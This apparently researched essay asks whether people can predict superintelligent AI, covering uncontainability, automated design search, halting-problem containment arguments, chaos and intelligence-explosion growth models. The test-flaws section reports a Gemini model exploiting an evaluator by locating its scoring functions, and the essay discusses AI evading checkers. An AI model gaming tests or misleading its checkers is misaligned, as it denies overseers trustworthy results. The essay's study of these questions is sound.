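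Ordinary players should regard a modern chess program as efficient relative to themselves. Arbital describes no agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity, except in very limited domains. Companies, which people sometimes call superintelligences, don't qualify, because a company's share price often jumps when the company abandons a mistake that investors had recognized for years.

A forecaster can infer from an agent's efficiency roughly the least it will achieve, but not the most, because the agent may have options that she can't think of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the title phrase for this and gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might think of running river water over the walls, but he would not think of an air conditioner. Even if someone showed him a drawing of one, he would not see why it should work, because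 he doesn't know the physics. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it has options like this, which people would not recognize as good even if they saw them in advance.

How much this matters depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a domain as rich if extra computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a person can explore all of it. A problem with a single hidden solution and no clues leading to it is not rich either. An example is a combination lock, where even a genius has to try the combinations one by one.

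That is true only as long as nobody drills the lock open. The entry *real is rich* claims that almost every real problem is a rich one, because real things are entangled with many others. For example, a player in a real chess match can also win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or moving the pieces while nobody is looking. The entry proposes assuming that any superintelligence whose options are not extremely restricted has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The number is meant to make a vague claim definite, and the entry gives no calculation for it.

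In a simple domain, a forecaster can list all of an agent's options and check what each would lead to. She may not know which one it will choose, but she knows the worst that could happen. In a rich domain, her list will be incomplete. The missing options are also more likely than average to be the agent's choice, because a capable agent searches for the best option, which may well be one she could not find. If she shows that a hundred plans she thought of are all harmless, she has still learned little about what the agent will do.

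Some knowledge seems solid enough to limit any agent, as Nielsen argued with his example of uncopyable quantum states. The entry *strong uncontainability* adds that people understand chemistry well enough to be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. It also gives the obvious objection that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do, and we may be no better placed. The objection seems weak for chemistry, because no tenth-century theory had passed nearly as many precise tests. It is much stronger for human psychology, where there is no comparable theory and new ways of manipulating people have often come as a surprise.

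### Uneven systems

An efficient agent is an idealization. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, whereas discussions of AI are usually about systems that are smarter in some ways. A system might be better than any engineer at designing chips and still misjudge what a customer is asking for. People may be able to name better actions than it takes, and predict some of its mistakes, in the areas where it is worse than they are.

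Language models have made at least one such mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models whether they would succeed at various tasks, and every model was overconfident. Since people could predict the direction of the error, none of these models was efficient on that question. The error may be shrinking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, and after each task asked them how confident they were. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than earlier models' did.

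People can also predict which tasks a model will succeed at. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates each task on 18 kinds of demand and compares the ratings with a profile of the model's abilities. For 15 language models, this predicted success on individual tasks better than rival methods did, particularly on new kinds of task. Like a chess player's Elo rating, the profile predicts performance, but it needs more than one number because the system's abilities are uneven.

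Researchers have had some success in predicting decisions as well as results. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief, and predicted the other answers from that number. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were harder to predict, and their choices depended more on how the question was worded.

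Greater capability therefore made these models more predictable, which is the opposite of Yampolskiy's rule of thumb. However, each decision had only two options, and the instructions often stated when to choose each. The predictor knew the goal and had a complete list of the options. She also took the model's beliefs from its own answers, so she never had to judge whether the patient was ill. All three advantages could disappear with a more capable agent that pursues an unknown goal in a complex domain.

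Asking a model how it will behave seems to work less well than asking it what it believes about a case. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' self-reports predict a model's behaviour better than its own self-reports do, with scores of 0.35 and 0.24. These self-reports seem to reflect knowledge of how AI systems generally behave, and little special knowledge of the model itself.

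On longer tasks, results are hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions. On their scale, a model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Average scores were low for every model. The models did tend to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in varying order. This is almost the reverse of Deep Blue, whose wins were easier to predict than its moves. Unlike Deep Blue, these models were not reliably capable of their tasks, so a forecaster lacked one of the things she needs to predict a result. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

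The mistakes of an uneven system can also be hard to foresee. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into a consistent part, where a model keeps making the same mistake, and a scattered part, where it goes wrong differently each time. The scattered share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. People can prepare for a mistake that a system always makes, but if its mistakes are scattered, they can estimate only how often it will go wrong, not what it will do.

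## Can people foresee what a search beyond human designs will find?

I. J. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would work on. Nobody has yet observed a superhuman designer, so nobody can directly test whether he was right to decline. But programs have searched for designs automatically for decades, and some of their results surprised the people who ran them.

### Design as search

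We can describe any design process as a search through a set of candidates, with a way to propose candidates and a test that scores them. A baker who wants a better loaf, for example, searches the possible combinations of ingredients, times and temperatures. She proposes a recipe, bakes it, tastes the result and then changes the recipe.

A baker will try only a tiny fraction of the possible recipes, because she starts from loaves she knows and varies the things she has learned to vary. Engineers limit themselves even more, and *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) explains why. To design a circuit from its full physics, a person would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. That is impractical, so engineers divide the circuit into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect each other,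 and combine them into larger units that follow the same rules. Engineers who work this way will never find circuits that break these rules, even though such circuits might work just as well.

An automated search doesn't need to follow human design rules, because it can improve a candidate without an explanation of how the candidate works. It can change the candidate at random, test it, and keep the change if the score goes up. After thousands of rounds, the best candidate may be unlike anything a person would have designed.

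The test scores circuits by their output, so two circuits with the same output get the same score, however different they are inside. Someone who knows the test can therefore predict that the winner will score well, as long as good candidates exist and the search can reach them. But they may have no idea how the winner will work, just as Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win without knowing which moves it would make.

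### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a search of this kind on a real chip, which users can rewire by loading a string of bits into it. He used 100 of its logic cells and wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. A clock would make this easy, but he allowed no clock or outside components. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly a hundred thousand times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

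The wiring depends on 1,800 bits, which gives about 10^542 possible circuits. The search began with 50 random circuits, none of which could do the task. It loaded each one onto the chip, played the tones for five seconds, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the tones. It then kept the best circuit and made 49 new ones by recombining and altering the better scorers. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

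To find out how the winning circuit worked, Thompson then held cells at fixed values and checked whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so under the usual model of such a chip they could not affect the result, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged performance. He suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

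The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip, which digital engineers can usually ignore. During the search, the chip stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output was no longer steady. When Thompson moved the winning circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

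Nobody could have predicted this mechanism from the engineers' model, because the model leaves out the effects that the circuit relied on. But Thompson foresaw the general kind of result. He had removed the usual design rules so that the search could use physical behaviour that engineers normally suppress.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it made moves that surprised the expert commentators, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the most famous of these, move 37, at 1 in 10,000.

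Fan Hui, the European champion, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's calculation of how likely a player was to choose the move. It therefore measures how unusual the move would be for a human, according to a model trained on human games, and not the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

A move that has a low probability under a model of human play can still be within human ability. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a move that DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win.

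Chance may also have made move 37 harder to foresee. In the blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of the move while playing against itself, and that a second run of the same training might never have explored such moves. If so, even a forecaster who perfectly understood the training method would also have needed to know the random choices the program made during training to predict the move.

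### Searches that improve AI training

A search that changes candidates at random wastes most of its tests. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, instead uses language models to suggest the changes. It keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the new versions with an evaluator that the user normally provides (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

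Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, the company's family of language models. This made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this is a small case of recursive self-improvement. The system also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, in the form of ordinary code that engineers can read and correct. The rule recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power on average.

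The same announcement describes tests on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. The matches might mean that people had already found the best possible answers, or that a language model trained on human writing tends to look where people have already looked.

Other researchers have since applied this kind of search more broadly to AI training. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a search with Claude 4.5 Opus cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a search that found a better way to further train a small model on mathematical reasoning. The model scored 69.4 per cent with this method, compared with 48.0 per cent with the standard method and 68.8 per cent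 with the best student solution.

Such searches have mostly found familiar kinds of improvements. The system in *PACEvolve* (2026) loaded data in advance because processors were waiting for it. It also changed how much text the model processes at once during different parts of training. The seven improvements in *AutoScientists* (2026) include changes to the model's starting values and final learning rate, both of which human researchers often adjust. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as structurally new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

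A forecaster could have listed most of these kinds of improvement beforehand, though probably not the exact settings. One likely reason is that these searches start from a working program that people wrote and use suggestions from models trained on human text, whereas Thompson's search started from random bits.

This is only weak evidence about later searches, because the models in the first of these studies date from 2025 and search methods are changing. In most earlier systems, a fixed procedure decides which past attempts the language model sees. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the model decides this, so a stronger model improves the search as well as the suggestions. Hardware searches may also be producing stranger results. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls a circuit that the system proposed "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google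 built it into its next AI chips. The announcement doesn't explain what was counterintuitive about the circuit, so outsiders cannot judge how far it departs from normal practice.

### Explaining a find afterwards

People may fail to foresee a design and still find it easy to explain once they have seen it. Fan Hui did not know what to make of move 37 at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. Thompson's circuit is harder to explain. He could identify the cells that mattered but could only guess how some of them acted, though more measurements might show how. Neither case is an example of a design that people could never explain.

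The evidence from chess is more systematic. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at chess without training on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in its network that people lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently stronger along the preferred lines, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know it but could learn it from examples, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

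Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
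| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the opponent's king less protected. Several moves later, this let AlphaZero give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The idea is easy enough to follow once explained, but a world-class player had not found it.

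The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved partly because the first puzzles primed them to look for odd moves. The selection of concepts is a bigger limitation. The researchers removed any concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Many of these may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position, rather than ideas people could not learn. Because of this filtering, the study cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

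An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involved giving up material for more space and more active pieces. He found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before he was taught the concept, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules, such as getting the king to safety early, which influence the ideas they consider. More examples might have helped him, or the concept might be especially hard for people.

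AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps with ours. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. A forecaster might therefore expect a superhuman search to rediscover some human ideas even if it starts without them, but she would still not know which new ideas it would add. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's new ideas only after seeing its moves.

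### Flaws in the test

A search finds whatever scores best, which may not be what its designers wanted. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a search for three-dimensional solar structures. The first runs produced designs that scored extremely high but could not exist. Some had tiers that floated in the air, and others exploited the discrete steps in the optics simulator. The researchers examined the winning designs with the help of a coding agent, changed the scoring or the simulator to rule out the impossible ones, and ran the search again. They repeated this as new kinds of impossible design turned up.

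A human designer would probably not have proposed a floating tier, so people could easily leave out a rule against one. Experts who used AlphaEvolve had a similar problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide the system towards valid solutions.

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find a rare flaw in the test. Suppose a correct test would score no design above 100, but an error in the actual test gives one candidate in a million a score of 150. An engineer who tries 50 random designs has a 0.005 per cent chance of coming across the error, so she could use the test for her whole career and think it was sound. A search that tries ten million will almost certainly find such a candidate and select it as the best.

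To predict the winner, a forecaster would therefore have to know the test's flaws as well as its purpose. People usually fix the flaws they know about, so most of those that remain are ones nobody has noticed. Even published tests can contain them. *AgentDiscover* reports that several evaluators in earlier research on automated discovery could be exploited.

Some exploits are easy to spot because their scores are implausibly high. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a cloud-computing task on which genuine solutions reached about 0.01. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote one program that searched the running software for the scoring functions and tried to use them to compare possible answers. Programs that cheated this way typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything over that limit. But a limit like this would miss cheats with modest scores and could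 not distinguish a real breakthrough from an exploit, so it would discard both.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an exploit can also spread through the population, because a candidate with a falsely high score may become the parent of many later ones. Its remedy is a separate AI agent that reads each program that passes the test and excludes suspected cheats, which helps only if that agent recognizes the trick.

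### What physics and experiment can limit

These cases support the view that superhuman design would produce things people cannot anticipate. Others expect physics, data and experiment to keep designs within foreseeable bounds. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a cautious position closer to the second view. They write that growth in finite systems usually meets friction and levels off, and that even a system far beyond human level would not be omnipotent. But they also say that nobody knows when friction would begin to slow automated AI research.

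Bounds on what a search can find are much more secure when they are based on well-tested physical laws than when they are based on engineers' simplifying assumptions. No solar structure can deliver more energy than it receives, no matter who or what designs it. Thompson's circuit obeyed the laws of physics but violated the simplifying assumption that cells affect each other only through the wires between them. That assumption works well for ordinary circuits because engineers design them to make it true. A search beyond human designs may reach cases where such assumptions fail.

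Forecasters also can't predict from physical laws alone which circuit a search will find. Those laws limit what any circuit on Thompson's chip could do, but all 10^542 possible settings of the chip obey them.

Experiments also limit how many candidates a search can test. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests of five seconds each. If each test had taken a day, the search would have taken nearly seven centuries. Where tests are slow, a search will probably have to stay closer to known designs. A superhuman designer might need far fewer tests because its proposals would be better. It could also replace slow experiments with a simulator, but the floating solar tiers show how errors in a simulator can lead to a bad design. Building the winning design would reveal that error, but might not reveal a dependence on local conditions like the one in Thompson's circuit.

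A forecaster may be able to predict the combined effect of many discoveries without foreseeing any of them. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year over the past decade, largely through many small improvements. A forecaster could have extended that trend without knowing what the next improvement would be, but she could have learned little from it about whether people would understand the resulting designs or what else those designs would do.

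## Do theorems about computation rule out prediction?

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves because it played better than they did. Two theorems about computation apply to every predictor, however capable. Some writers have concluded from them that nobody can ever be sure whether a superintelligent machine will do harm.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that counts to ten, while others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

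To see why, suppose that someone has written one, called Checker. A second programmer can then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and works like this:

1. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If Checker answers yes, Contrary runs for ever.
3. If Checker answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if Checker predicts that it will run for ever. Checker is wrong either way, so no procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

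Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a short program that is hard to prove safe. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that there is no such number. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, so the program looks safe, but proving it safe would also prove the conjecture.

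In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Printing the word "yes" is one example. Given any program X, we can write a new program that runs X silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if X stops. So a procedure that could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes" would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

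The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that one can always check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but that safety depends on what the machine does.

### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. They imagine a procedure that examines a machine's program and the state of the world and decides whether the machine will harm people. They then construct a program that runs some computation and, if the computation finishes, takes a harmful action. This program does harm only if the computation stops, so a procedure that always decided correctly would solve the halting problem.

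They extend the argument from this program to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to carry out any computation that any computer can, with inputs as complex as the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. They add that, by Rice's theorem, people might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. The Max Planck Society's press release was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

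Alfonseca and colleagues themselves draw a much milder practical conclusion, which is that a checker would at best have an error rate that could be made as small as one likes but never zero. Their definition of containment is also demanding, since the strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. An engineer who accepts false alarms could instead block every action that she cannot prove harmless. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though the machine would be useless if she could prove very little.

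In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argues that designers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

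Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, works for restricted kinds of programs. But they think a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

### Proofs about particular programs

The operating-system kernel seL4 suggests that the restriction need not be so severe. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. They later proved that a program running on seL4 cannot alter memory it has no permission to alter. This holds for any program, including Pérez-Acle's search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A system can therefore run arbitrary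 programs and still be provably unable to do a particular thing.

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they cover only what is in the specification. A program running on seL4 could still display a lie that leads someone to do harm. If a superintelligent machine can talk to people, much of the harm it might do would be of this kind, and nobody knows how to specify such harm exactly.

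Alfonseca and colleagues also give an example of how hard it can be to prove whether a tiny program halts. About 40 Turing machines, the idealized computers used in the theory, had only five internal states and seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled the question. Their computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. But Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the methods needed must become more complex without limit as the machines get larger, and an AI system is far larger than any of these.

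AI systems would also keep changing during an intelligence explosion. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from operations already proved safe, with a guarantee that the system always finishes. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a proof about one fixed system doesn't carry over to whatever it turns itself into. He argues that no procedure can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar claim about whether a program's changes to itself are improvements.

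These results also concern all programs at once, so they don't rule out proving something about a particular successor. However, a machine that had to approve its successors by proof would face a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem.

### Why trained networks are harder

Nobody has a proof like seL4's for a large language model, but the halting problem is not the main reason. One pass through a standard model takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes, and Zhang and colleagues note that a single pass can carry out only a limited class of computations. A model that keeps generating text and taking it as input can do more, and may run indefinitely. In principle, someone could check a single pass on every possible input, but with 1,000-word inputs and a 100,000-word vocabulary, there are 10^5,000 inputs to check.

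The researchers who verified the seL4 kernel proved something about each part of its code and combined the results, so they did not have to test inputs one at a time. They could do this because people had written the code in parts with known purposes. Training a model produces billions of numbers that nobody organized for people to understand. There is also usually no exact specification to prove the model meets, because people cannot yet define things like harmful text precisely enough.

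Researchers can prove narrow properties of some networks, for example that no slight change to a particular image will alter how the network classifies it. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of an annual contest for tools that produce such proofs (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). These proofs are still very far from a proof about how a language model will behave, but no theorem shows that the gap can't be closed.

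### When there is no shortcut

Real computers have limited time, so a checker only has to predict what a program does within a limit, such as its first hour. Someone can find out whether the program does anything forbidden in that hour by running it for an hour in isolation. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a relative of Contrary, a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before the hour is up is wrong.

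In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that such trouble came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. CSER similarly says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but a capable machine trying to mislead its checkers could write such a program.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram made the broader claim that many simple and natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can work out the result with much less effort than going through every step. With compound interest, by contrast, nobody needs to calculate each year's balance, because savings at 3 per cent a year grow by a factor of 1.03^1000 in a thousand years.

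Wolfram's best-known example of an irreducible process is Rule 30, which he discusses in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It starts from a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. In each new row, a cell's colour depends only on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours, according to a fixed rule. The middle column looks random, and nobody has found a real shortcut to its millionth cell or proved that none exists.

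If an AI system's reasoning is irreducible, predicting exactly what it will do could take as much computation as the reasoning itself. As with Deep Blue, a forecaster could get the answer first by running a copy of the system on a faster computer. She could hardly do this for a whole intelligence explosion, because the companies involved would be using much of the world's best hardware, and some of the steps would be experiments in the physical world.

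But a forecaster may not need the exact steps. In every long run of Rule 30 that people have computed, about half the cells in the middle column are black. Gas pressure is a more useful example. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and no computer could follow all their collisions. Yet a school formula is enough to calculate that heating a sealed bottle of air from 20°C to 50°C will raise the pressure by about 10 per cent.

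The formula works because pressure is an average over an enormous number of collisions, each of which has little effect. The computing power needed for a given AI performance has fallen steadily, largely through many small improvements, and this fall may be predictable for the same reason. If progress came to depend on a single large discovery, or on what one machine decides to do, averaging could no longer make it predictable.

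### Chaos and the pinball table

Even a forecaster with unlimited computing power could not predict everything, because she would also need to know the starting conditions. In a chaotic process, tiny differences in those conditions grow exponentially. Heninger calculates how quickly they grow on a simplified pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023).

In his example, a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least L = 5 cm wide. Suppose the ball's path is a small distance d away from where the forecaster thinks it is. Because the disc is round, the surface where the ball hits is tilted by at least d/R from the angle the forecaster expects. Reflection doubles this error, so by the time the ball reaches the next disc, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d.

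The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at 10^-10 m, about the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If a person knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, their forecast is off by just over 1 cm after three bounces and 6 cm after four. A machine that measures a million times more precisely can forecast only as far as eleven bounces.

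Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. This seems too strict, because the uncertainty principle restricts a heavy steel ball much less than a single atom. But the exact figure hardly matters, since making the initial error ten million times smaller would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more generally that some microscopic uncertainties cannot be removed, so chaos limits prediction at any level of intelligence.

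Heninger goes too far in also concluding that chaos puts a ceiling on an agent's abilities, on the grounds that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. As he says himself, expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that unpredictable bounces are therefore no evidence of how high a player can score. The same reader adds that fast corrections can make up for poor forecasts, as in fusion reactors, where high-speed control systems confine a chaotic plasma. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that prediction has limits, such as about two weeks for weather, but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting people.

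Some of what people cannot foresee about an intelligence explosion is unforeseeable because of how the world works, not because the machines are more intelligent than people. A storm that shuts down a chip factory for a month could change which company builds the next system first, and no machine could have forecast that storm a year earlier. A superhuman machine would have to plan under the same limit, so forecasters can expect it to avoid plans that depend on next year's weather, or to keep correcting its course as events unfold. They might still predict the outcome if they know the machine's goal.

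## Can the speed and date of an explosion be calculated?

Economists forecast a country's total growth with an equation, without trying to foresee each invention that will contribute to it. Researchers have tried the same with an intelligence explosion, usually starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The growth equation

In the notation that recent work on AI uses, the equation is

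dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, roughly how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. E is the amount of research labour, t is time and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

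Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · A^(−β) · E^λ. Each time the software doubles in quality, new ideas become harder to find, which divides this growth rate by 2^β. With a fixed number of researchers, progress therefore slows, and a company that wants to keep it steady has to hire more and more people.

AI can change this because better software supplies more labour. As Ord explains, the total amount of AI labour is the computing power available multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If AI systems do all the research and their computing power stays fixed, labour is proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and merging the constants gives

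dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

Each doubling of quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β, because new ideas become harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

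When ε is positive, one can also calculate when the equation reaches infinity. The quantity A^(−ε) falls towards zero as A grows, and under this equation it falls at a constant rate. It reaches zero after a time

T* = 1/(εg)

where g is the growth rate at the start. A forecaster therefore needs only two numbers, g and ε. But the clock starts when AI takes over the research, and the equation gives no date for that. Chan and colleagues report that some experts expect it within the next few years.

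Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This is a good reason to expect faster growth than the equation gives, but the equation also leaves out obstacles that could slow growth.

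### Nine doublings in seventeen months

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets out and extends an example from Chan and colleagues. The central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. The extra labour then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64, but new ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2.01, so progress is 1.31 times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 0.76 times as long, or 3.4 months.

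Each later doubling is shorter in the same proportion, so the ninth takes about 16 days and all nine take 17.3 months. By then the software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress is about eleven times as fast. Dong Jing (董静) rounds this result in the Chinese press report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, writing that after about a year and a half, AI makes a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 19 months in total, and Chan and colleagues take this as the point where the model breaks down.

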